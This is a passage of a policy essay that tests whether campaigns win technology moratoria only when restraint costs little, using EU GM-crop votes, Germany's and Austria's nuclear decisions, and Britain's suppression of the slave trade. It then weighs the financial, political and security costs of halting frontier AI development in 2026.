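If low cost determined whether governments restricted GM crops, those with large biotechnology interests should have been the most reluctant to do so. Smart and colleagues collected votes on 50 applications from December 2003 to early 2015. They found no reliable record for the moratorium itself, when there was little voting.

The table below shows the share of its votes that each of the fifteen countries cast in favour at the ministerial stage, beside its position in June 1999. The shares come from converting the results of a statistical model in which Smart and colleagues predicted votes from the country's identity alone. This conversion is possible because such a model reproduces how often each country voted in favour. Abstentions count as votes against because they also helped to prevent a majority.

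| Position in June 1999 | Votes in favour, 2004–15 |
|---|---|
| Called for a suspension | Denmark 60%, France 23%, Greece 5%, Italy 5%, Luxembourg 0% |
| Would authorise nothing until shown to be harmless | Netherlands 100%, Finland 95%, Sweden 88%, Belgium 65%, Spain 63%, Germany 47%, Austria 0% |
| Signed neither declaration | Britain 86%, Portugal 77%, Ireland 54% |

Britain and the Netherlands fit the prediction. Britain was the home of Zeneca, whose farm business went into Syngenta, and the Netherlands had a strong biotechnology sector. But France and Germany each voted in favour less than half the time, even though both were homes of Aventis and Germany also had Bayer and the chemical company BASF. Finland and Portugal supported most applications, although neither had a large GM seed company to protect.

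About two-thirds of the votes were on crops from developers based outside Europe, and where the developer was based made no significant difference to the result. This counts against the idea that Europe was simply protecting its seed companies from American ones, but it does not test the separate claim about pesticide makers.

According to Smart and colleagues, the political scientists Monika Mühlböck and Jale Tosun found that public fear of GMOs, farming's share of employment, the share of organic farming and the minister's party all influenced how countries voted. Public fear counts toward the cost of continuing, and so do organic farmers, as a business group that wants restrictions.

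These votes probably exaggerate how many governments would have accepted an actual loss. Ministers never reached a qualified majority in this period, so the decision always passed to the Commission. A government could vote against GM soya to please its voters and still expect the shipments to arrive. During the earlier moratorium, the Commission was not approving crops, so opposition had real consequences.

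### What the trade dispute added

The United States challenged the moratorium at the WTO in 2003. Stephan writes that the panel ruled against the Europeans on all the major issues in 2006, but that the ruling settled little because the two sides were evenly matched in economic power and deeply divided. Bernauer had predicted in 2003 that the WTO would find such a conflict very difficult to resolve.

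The WTO case had not begun when governments committed themselves to the moratorium in 1999, so it added nothing to the cost at that point, although governments could have foreseen some American retaliation. The case may have ended the moratorium sooner, since the Commission approved Bt11 nine months after the WTO set up its panel. But the moratorium also ended just after its supporters obtained the labelling and tracing rules they had demanded. The verdict cannot have ended it, because approvals had resumed two years earlier.

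The approvals that followed suggest that trade pressure affected imports more than cultivation. Grain exporters wanted access to the European market, and the EU approved dozens of GM crops for import. The exporters had little interest in whether European farmers planted the same crops. According to Stephan, the Commission failed to make governments lift their national bans on growing GM crops, and by 2012 it had approved only two varieties for cultivation, a maize and a potato. In 2015 a new law let governments prohibit cultivation on their own territory. Europe thus relaxed the restrictions that angered its trading partners, and the ones it kept mostly cost seed companies and its own farmers money.

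### Gene-edited plants

Gene editing gave European governments a reason to reconsider. It lets breeders change a plant's DNA at chosen points, often without adding any from an unrelated species. Most of the crops that Europe refused in the late 1990s contained DNA from unrelated species, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to insects.

In July 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that gene-edited organisms fall under the GMO legislation. The Commission proposed relaxing the rules for plants in 2023, and the Council and the European Parliament adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028 (European Commission, 2026), so the old rules cover gene-edited plants until then.

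The regulation creates two categories of plants. A plant belongs to the first if its changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once regulators confirm this, the plant is exempt from the GMO rules, although seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. Plants with more complex changes belong to the second category. They still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and governments may ban their cultivation.

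The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) states that the EU's law on new genomic techniques should "enhance the competitiveness of the Union agri-food sector" and contribute to the EU's strategic autonomy. A speaker quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* said that Parliament had chosen innovation, competitiveness and food security by approving the techniques. AgriBusiness Global's *Seed Industry Applauds EU Approval of New Genomic Techniques Regulation* reports that the German seed company KWS called the law important for Europe's ability to compete in plant breeding. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) points out that Britain had already passed a law in 2023 to ease the rules in England.

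All five governments that had called for a suspension in June 1999 voted for the law in the Council. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the minutes of the Council of the European Union (2026). Inf'OGM reported that the eighteen supporters represented 66.59 per cent of the EU's population. They needed 65 per cent, so the law would have failed if a country the size of Portugal had changed sides.

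Countries' support again did not match the size of their domestic industries. Germany has seed and chemical companies but abstained because its ministers could not agree, according to Table.Media's *Reform of EU rules on genetic engineering* (2025). Romania, which had backed almost every GM crop between 2007 and 2015, voted against.

Worry about competitiveness is only one explanation for the change. Laboratories often cannot tell a simple gene-edited plant from a conventionally bred one, so the old rules would have been hard to enforce. The Council also cited scientific evidence about the plants' safety. Some objections to the earlier crops may have less force when the plants contain no genetic material from another species, in which case governments also had less reason to keep refusing them. However, Austria argued that dropping risk assessments for the first category violated the precautionary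 principle, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Slovakia and a group of organic breeders have since challenged the regulation in court, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026.

The reform's limits suggest that competitiveness was not enough by itself. Crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old legislation, and the Council saw no indication that those requirements needed to change. Even a gene-edited plant cannot enter the first category if breeders designed it to tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, the main traits of the crops that campaigners fought in the 1990s. The reform also leaves out animals and microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

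The Commission warned about lost investment in 2003, when the moratorium was still in force, but Europe kept almost all GM crops out of its fields for the next two decades. It relaxed the rules only for a technique that it could present as an extension of ordinary breeding. Fear of falling behind seems to have led to looser rules only where the public objected least.

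## Costly restraint that campaigns won anyway

The test moratorium and the European crop halt were both fairly low-cost by the standards of the governments that chose them, but this doesn't show that low cost was necessary. If 80 out of 100 campaigns ask for a low-cost halt, 20 ask for a high-cost one, and one in ten succeeds in each group, then eight of the ten successes will be low-cost. Anyone who studies only the successes may conclude that low cost brought them about, even though both groups succeeded at the same rate.

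To find out whether a low cost of restraint helps campaigns win moratoria, we need to look at costly moratoria and at campaigns that failed. However, nobody has a full list of campaigns, and those that fail early often leave few records.

Three halts look expensive enough to test the claim that campaigns win only when restraint costs little: Germany's exit from nuclear power, Austria's refusal to open a finished reactor, and Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade. All three are extreme cases, so they don't show how often such campaigns win.

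### Germany's exit from nuclear power

The German Greens grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s. When they governed with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005, the coalition set a slow timetable for closing the country's reactors. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Huge protests broke out in Germany, and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. Merkel announced an end to nuclear power months after her government finished signing the extension deals, according to the broadcaster DW. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

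One common estimate is that the extension would have earned the operators about €73 billion in extra profits, but the sum depends on electricity prices. The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, expected €94 billion if prices rose moderately, which it thought more likely, and a little over €57 billion if they stayed level, according to *Entscheidung für Atomkraft stößt auf Widerstand*, an article critical of the extension. The article also reports the institute's estimate that the state would collect 44 to 46 per cent of the profits under existing taxes. So even on the lowest profit figure, Merkel's government gave up about €25 billion in public revenue, most of which would have arrived over later decades.

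The operators went to court. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the exit had violated some of their property rights, and in 2020 it rejected the government's first compensation plan, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. A settlement in 2021 gave four companies about €2.4 billion, less than a twentieth of the lowest profit estimate, and more than half of it went to Vattenfall.

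The two sums are so far apart because they use different baselines. Much of the settlement paid for electricity that the companies could still have generated under the pre-2010 timetable. Germany's environment ministry valued RWE's unused allowance from its closed Mülheim-Kärlich reactor at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, or €860 million in all. The court did not make the state pay for the extra electricity it had promised in 2010. The law in force in March 2011 was the extension, which Merkel's own government had passed because it wanted the reactors to run, although a defender of the low-cost view can say that she mostly restored an older timetable and that the companies lost a benefit they had held for a few months.

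Germany had coal, gas, wind and solar power to fall back on, the closures took more than a decade, and no rival army gained from them. A defender of the low-cost condition can cite these facts, but they were just as true in 2010, when the same government extended the reactors' operating lives, so they cannot explain why it changed its mind. Public feeling had changed, and probably Merkel's own view of the danger too. A reactor that seems more likely to fail is worth less, so Fukushima may have lowered the cost of restraint as well as raising the cost of continuing.

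France and Britain kept their reactors after the accident, so the accident alone did not produce Germany's exit from nuclear power. Germany also had a party and a movement that had opposed nuclear power for more than thirty years. But the researcher who credited protest with 30 to 50 percentage points of the crop halt credited it with only 10 to 30 points of the nuclear exit.

Germany also kept to its nuclear phase-out when the cost of doing so clearly rose. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and energy prices soared, Belgium delayed its nuclear exit and France invested in new reactors, but Germany kept its last three plants open for only a few extra months. By then the operators had spent a decade preparing to close, so the closures fit path dependence better than a fresh weighing of costs.

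Germany's reactor closures are good evidence against the claim that campaigns win moratoria only when restraint costs little, if we measure cost in money. A defender of the claim can measure it in votes instead, because by the spring of 2011 closing reactors may have lost Merkel hardly any support. But anyone who does so accepts that a government can give up tens of billions of euros when enough voters demand it.

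### Austria's unopened reactor

Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and never switched it on. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to open it and called a referendum he expected to win. On 5 November 1978 voters rejected the plant by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month.

The plant belonged to publicly owned electricity companies, so taxpayers and customers bore the loss. Estimates that include upkeep and interest put it at around 14 billion schillings, or roughly €1 billion. Most of this money had been spent by 1978, when Austria stopped the plant before receiving any benefit from it. Stopping at that point was probably more costly than stopping earlier, because a finished reactor produces cheap electricity and is therefore worth more to its owners than a half-built one.

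Without the organised campaign against the plant, there would have been no referendum. In the western province of Vorarlberg, where people had already fought a planned Swiss reactor across the border, more than 80 per cent voted no. But Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some of his opponents a reason to vote against a plant they did not otherwise mind. With such a small margin, either group could have decided the result.

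The argument that restraint was low-cost is stronger for Austria than for Germany. Austria had plenty of hydropower, it could burn coal instead, and nobody's security depended on the reactor. Kreisky also never agreed to the halt in advance. The referendum gave the decision to voters, each of whom would bear only a tiny part of the bill.

But accepting that last point as a defence would make almost any national loss count as low-cost once millions of people vote on it. Referendums should then stop technologies easily, and they don't. Swiss voters three months later narrowly rejected a measure that would have let people living near a planned reactor block it, and Californians have rejected even a labelling requirement for genetically engineered food.

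### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

When Britain suppressed the slave trade, its government abandoned a profitable business that its rivals were free to take over. But the slave trade was not a technology. Nobody gave up an invention or the hope of a better one, so the case cannot show how leaders treat gains that are still speculative.

Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies, and for decades the navy hunted slave ships off West Africa. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated the average yearly cost to Britain between 1808 and 1867:

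| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trading and supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| **Total given** | **1.78%** |

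The rows actually add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have also counted those exports as part of the slave trade. They also estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mainly from disease.

The historian Alan Lester objects to campaigners who quote the total as the price of the naval patrols. He points out that the first item in the original table, which includes the patrols, comes to only 0.05 per cent, and that most of the rest is money Britons would have made by continuing to profit from slavery. He is right to correct people who want to celebrate the navy, but forgone earnings are what we should count when measuring restraint.

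A better objection is that ministers in 1807 did not expect to lose this much, because they thought other countries would soon follow. Few did, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. British governments nevertheless went further, and in 1833 Parliament granted slave owners £20 million, about 5 per cent of GDP according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Kaufmann and Pape report that paying this off was expected to require a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for ten years.

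Campaigners did much to bring about Britain's action against the slave trade and slavery. In 1791–92 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, at a time when few people could vote. In 1833 they sent more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Protestants outside the Church of England formed the core of the movement, and after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about a fifth of the electorate. The gap between the two main parties was often smaller than that, so neither party could safely ignore these voters. In 1841 a government that tried to admit cheap slave-grown sugar lost its majority over the issue and fell.

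The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols, which at their peak took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet. They found that ideology was the main reason members voted to keep the patrols, as Marginal Revolution recounts.

One reply is that abolition cost Britain little because slavery was already failing. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were in decline and that British capitalism no longer needed them. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian Seymour Drescher answered that the slave system was still expanding in 1807 and that Britain had a chance to take over nearly all of the trade. Ryden (2003) revived part of Williams's case in *Does Decline Make Sense?*. Earlier historians had used London sugar prices, which wartime shipping charges and inflation had pushed up. Ryden used Jamaican prices,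 corrected them for inflation, and found a long fall in prices and a financial crisis among planters just before abolition.

A glut of sugar would have made it easier to stop importing slaves. According to a review of Ryden's later book in sehepunkte (2009), this argument seems to have persuaded enough members of the House of Lords. The reviewer finds the argument plausible but notes that it played little part in the Commons. The glut also explains only the abolition of 1807. World demand for sugar grew in the following decades, and Britain kept up the campaign while its competitors supplied that demand with slave labour.

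Kaufmann and Pape present Britain's abolition of the slave trade as the most expensive case of its kind, but they also offer a more convincing version of the reply that its cost was low. The Tories, who usually held power, found it easier to give way on the slave trade than on Catholic rights or electoral reform, because the losses fell mostly overseas and left the political order at home intact. Between 1796 and 1807, the West Indian planters and merchants could count on only 20 to 36 firm supporters in the Commons. Abolition may therefore have required little sacrifice from the politicians who decided on it, even though it was expensive for the country.

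This keeps the claim true for 1807, since the cost that matters is the cost to the decision-maker, but makes it far less useful for prediction. If a country can give up well over 1 per cent of its income because the people who lose it have few allies in parliament, the size of an industry is a poor guide to whether a campaign can stop it.

The reply about security is the strongest. Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* points out that by 1807 victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion, and that Parliament knew the United States would probably end slave imports the next year. The patrols did later cause quarrels with other powers, and Britain's behaviour depended on how strong the other power was. Britain authorised searches of Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845 without those countries' consent. When it claimed a right to check ships flying the American flag in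 1841, it backed down after fierce opposition. In 1845 it also suspended a search agreement with France. The navy moved ships away from the patrols for the Opium War and the Crimean War.

Britain thus accepted heavy financial losses but avoided serious military risk where it could. Germany and Austria faced no comparable risk when they decided. The three cases are evidence against the idea that campaigns can win only restraint that costs little money, but they do not show whether a campaign can win a halt from leaders who expect a military rival to overtake them.

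### A cheap halt that campaigners did not get

Disarmament groups had wanted a permanent end to nuclear tests since the 1950s. In 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a treaty that banned all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification required a two-thirds majority.

By then the United States had not tested a nuclear weapon for seven years, and its laboratories had a programme for maintaining warheads without testing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty, whereas the chiefs of 1958 had opposed even a temporary halt. Polls showed large majorities in favour of the treaty.

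Opponents disputed that the treaty required little sacrifice. They doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and that ageing warheads would stay reliable, and a permanent ban would have ruled out later testing. Even so, the United States had less to lose than in 1958, when the Pentagon still had a list of new weapons it wanted to test.

The most likely explanation for the Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty is that senators had even less to lose by refusing. Few had reason to fear for their seats over tests that had already stopped, and Republicans had little wish to hand Clinton a victory. A low-cost halt can therefore fail if nobody in power will suffer for refusing it. The Commission's approval of Bt 176 maize in January 1997 also counts against the idea that low cost is enough, because opponents failed to stop it even though Europe had hardly any GM harvest to lose.

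### How abandoned technologies look afterwards

People usually judge what a halt gave up only after the technology is gone, when the technology may look worthless. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes this problem in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget proposals that nobody built. When a state gives up a valuable technology because of its risks, later observers may assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

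In hindsight, successful restraint looks like a smaller sacrifice than it was, which matters for the view that campaigns win moratoria only when restraint costs little. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. In the 1950s, most Swedes and leading Social Democrats wanted the bomb, though it is easy to say now that Sweden never needed it. Sweden gave up its programme in 1968, after public opinion had turned against it and the governing Social Democrats risked a split.

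Sweden is still not a clear case of a campaign winning restraint that weakened the country's security. The government had also concluded that a small nuclear arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war. Maas accepts that officials often dropped a technology because they thought it would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something else. He attributes only a few cases to moral concerns, treaty commitments or public pressure. His warning is a reason to distrust hindsight, but it does not prove that abandoned technologies were valuable. Hindsight could not have shaped the German profit estimates of 2010, because they predate the decision to close the reactors.

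A halt can also keep a technology from improving. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes how this happened to nuclear power. American safety oversight raised the cost of building plants about tenfold, so companies built fewer and learned less about building them cheaply. Nuclear power remained uncompetitive in many places, partly because of the restrictions, so judging by its present price underestimates what countries gave up.

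AI Impacts looked for technologies that people held back from despite large incentives. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three it has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Cooling the planet through geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
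| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total |

On these figures, societies have given up far more than Germany or Austria did. But AI Impacts says its biggest reason for doubt is that we do not know who could have collected the value. A vaccine that arrived two months earlier would have saved many lives, but the manufacturer might have earned little more, because demand was not changing that quickly. Regulators had even less to gain, because the public blames them for approving something harmful and gives them little credit for approving something good.

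This fits the low-cost view, which counts only the decision-maker's losses. It also means that a large estimate of a technology's total value does not show that a halt is impossible. To judge that, we need to know how much of the value the decision-maker expects to receive.

Mass campaigns were only partly responsible for restraint in these cases. Climate scientists and small activist groups held back geoengineering research, and ethics boards blocked most trials that would have infected volunteers. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* examines when ethical concerns or risks to other people can overcome large incentives. Because the project collects cases where restraint won, it can show that restraint sometimes prevails despite large incentives, but not how often. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* acknowledges that most technologies never face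 a ban or crushing regulation, and that successful bans take a concerted effort.

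## The case that halting frontier AI would be too expensive to win

Frontier AI differs from nuclear testing in 1958 and GM crops in 1999. Businesses already pay billions of dollars for it, and most of the gains that investors and governments expect are still to come.

A leader who halted frontier AI might have to give up a great deal of money, as Germany did when it closed its nuclear reactors, and risk letting a military rival pull ahead.

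### Who could order a halt

In the United States, Congress could ban companies from training stronger models, either with the president's signature or by overriding a veto. The researcher who studied GM crops for lessons about AI protest argued in 2023 that the country could impose a temporary halt alone because it controls so much of the hardware. A president who agreed to a halt would risk slowing growth, lowering share prices and weakening the American position against China. Members of Congress would also risk losing investment in their districts and the goodwill of donors.

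China's leaders could halt frontier AI work in Chinese laboratories, but they have set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a long halt would probably prevent that. If Chinese laboratories were behind American ones when the halt began, it would also keep them behind, just as American scientists in 1958 expected a nuclear test halt to keep the Soviet Union behind the United States.

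A company's board can stop only that company's work, and customers can then switch to a competitor. Most directors also answer to shareholders who want a profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a partial exception. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, describes a trust with no financial stake that can elect most of the directors. The company's legal form also requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Anthropic's board therefore has more freedom than most to accept a loss, but the company would still lose customers if it stopped alone.

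### What the companies spend and earn

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the whole year grew after January:

| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
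| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| **Total** | **over $640 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

Some of this money went to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the sums are far larger than any in the European crop dispute. Worldwide sales of GM seed were about $2.3 billion in 1999. The four companies invested that much on an average day in the third quarter of 2026, or every two days after adjusting for inflation.

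The gap is smaller but still large when we compare sales with sales. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That is five times what the whole GM seed industry sold in all of 1999, without adjusting for inflation. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

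Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The charge came mostly from notes that investors can convert into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Without this and several other charges, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. The net loss therefore mainly reflects how much investors expect Anthropic to earn.

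Older technology companies are giving up present profit for AI. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue rose 26 per cent in the third quarter while its costs rose 68 per cent, so its operating income fell 37 per cent. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was working towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Managers' willingness to accept results like these is better evidence than their speeches that they must expect a large return.

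### Money spent and gains forgone

A halt would cost a company the revenue it expected to earn beyond its future costs, which these sums do not measure directly. The four largest spenders have made more than $2 trillion of capital investments over their lifetimes, but that money is already spent whether they stop or continue. Planned investment is not a loss either, because a company that cancels a data centre keeps the money it would have spent.

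Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has spent $100 billion on a data centre. It could earn $12 billion a year there by running its existing models, or $20 billion if it also trained and sold a stronger one. A halt would cost the company $8 billion a year, whether the data centre had cost $10 billion or $500 billion.

Now suppose the company borrowed the $100 billion and owes its lenders $15 billion a year, which it can pay only with the stronger model. The halt still destroys $8 billion a year of earnings, but now it also makes the company default. That ruins the company and hurts the lenders, who may include banks and pension funds. Debt gives more people a reason to oppose the halt and makes their losses more sudden.

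Tully reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion for computing capacity, with partners that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. It must pay about 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion, even if it does not use the capacity. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and analysts expected its share sale to raise another $100 billion. The rest has to come mainly from future revenue or more fundraising, and a halt would make both harder. If Anthropic then failed to pay, its partners would suffer too.

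Shareholders also make expected gains matter politically. In October 2026 investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when its shares began trading. That is about 550 to 620 times its annual adjusted operating profit, estimated by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. Almost all of that value depends on future growth, much of which would presumably come from stronger models.

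Few European farmers had begun to rely on GM crops, whereas many people already have a stake in frontier AI. Most of the expected gains from AI are still in the future, but shareholders have already paid for them. If a government announced a halt, share prices would fall the same day, and people would see the loss in their savings. On the low-cost view, this combination of existing stakes and gains that are not yet secure is the worst one for a campaign.

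Boards have recently seen how investors respond to disappointing growth. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value, or about $500 billion, in one day in October 2026 after its revenue and earnings fell short of expectations. Investors worried about its search business, although revenue from its cloud business had more than doubled. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4 per cent that week after revenue from Azure, its cloud service, grew by 48 per cent. Directors who ordered a halt on their own would be choosing slower growth and could expect to lose their jobs.

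### Growth and the president

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The government had first estimated 3.4 per cent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI data centres and software.

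Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the first estimate showed spending on computers and related equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent. Citing the growth figures on his way to a rally, President Trump told reporters that "the country is doing unbelievably well". He would find it hard to halt an industry that contributes to the growth figures he cites in his speeches.

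In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) attributes almost all the growth in investment to AI. He also argues that consumers are spending more because their shares have risen in value. If he is right, a fall in AI share prices would reduce spending even in shops and restaurants unconnected to AI.

Yet AI's direct contribution to growth is much smaller once imports are counted. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company buys $1 billion of foreign chips for a data centre, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and GDP does not change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter AI-related investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted. Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил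 рост ВВП США* (2026) reports that Russian analysts put the subtraction at about 1.5 percentage points. It may have been unusually large because some importers were hurrying to beat a tariff due in December.

A halt would reduce both the investment and the imports, and would free workers and materials for other uses. Baker notes that some businesses could not find builders, that investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025, and that computer prices were rising at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent. Data-centre builders could eventually find other work, but perhaps not before the next election.

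The greater danger to a president is therefore probably a fall in the stock market. Baker believes that AI is a bubble and that the economy is vulnerable to its collapse. If so, many of the gains that shareholders would lose in a halt were never going to arrive, and the economic cost is lower than share prices suggest. But even if the country as a whole would lose little, a president can expect a halt to be politically damaging, because voters would blame whoever ordered it if the bubble burst that day. If the bubble burst by itself, they might blame investors and technology companies instead.

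### Fear of a rival

Eisenhower's scientists could tell him that a test halt would preserve the American lead, partly because heavy warheads were already near their practical limit. No one can give a president the same assurance about AI, because its limit is unknown. A country that continued in secret might make a minor improvement, or it might gain abilities that its rivals cannot match.

Recent discoveries make the second possibility harder to dismiss. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect private data for decades (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. An intelligence agency would want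 to make such a discovery before a foreign agency did, and its officials would probably tell the president so.

The same discovery can also support a halt. If a company's own models can weaken the systems that keep everyone's data private, then continuing carries a security risk, just as halting does. Which risk seems larger depends on whether leaders are more afraid of what a rival might build or what their own companies might. Military and intelligence officials have usually worried more about the rival, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1958.

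Military use is another reason to oppose a halt. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, so the technology has been part of military planning for years. A halt to training stronger models would leave existing military systems in place, just as the nuclear test moratorium left existing warheads. But commanders who expect the next generation of models to be much better would still see a halt as a loss, especially if they thought China would have those models.

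American chip policy shows that officials will accept economic losses to stay ahead in AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, even though this reduces American chipmakers' sales. Many politicians say that the country must win an AI race, but the export controls are more convincing evidence because they hurt an important American industry.

The fear of a rival is a much stronger objection to one country halting alone than to a joint halt. For that reason, the limits that AI companies have proposed would apply to all of them. A joint halt would still require each government to believe that the other had stopped. That was hard even with nuclear tests, which seismometers can detect, and AI training can't be detected that way.

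### Opposition in Washington

Companies that would lose money from a halt can spend money to prevent one. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments for the 2026 elections. Knowing that this money is available may be enough to influence members of Congress, even those the group doesn't target.

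VandeHei and Allen report that in November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans. In the farm economists' model, such requests from industry should have made regulation easier, because an official who agreed would please the companies instead of angering them. But Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for oversight in September. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported within days of his call that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

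David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the legislation that Amodei wants "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly a lab with a single family of models, but that businesses adapting many small models for their own use could not afford them.

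As a hypothetical example, if an audit cost $5 million per model, a company that earned $20 billion from one model would barely notice the expense. A firm that sold 50 customised models, each earning $200,000 a year, would have to pay $250 million for audits on revenue of $10 million, and would close.

Expense is a good objection to a law that covers every model, but lawmakers could avoid most of it by covering only the most capable ones. Such a law would leave out some risks, since safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. The objection is weaker against a halt on frontier training, because the largest laboratories would bear most of the loss. They might still gain something if the halt stopped newcomers from catching up, much as pesticide makers could gain from restrictions on GM crops.

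Sacks also thinks the danger is smaller than the companies say. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the laboratories they could slow down by themselves, and that legal liability should discipline AI instead of a system of government approvals. That would be the cheapest form of restraint for the government, but it would leave each company to decide alone, which is when stopping costs a company most.

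The government's reluctance may also reflect weak pressure for a halt. Washington had lost patience with the industry's leaders by October, when *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described them as becoming a "monumental political liability". But politicians can distance themselves from unpopular executives without supporting a halt. No threat comparable to the loss of allies that Dulles feared has yet forced an American president to choose between AI and something equally important.

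### An argument about railways

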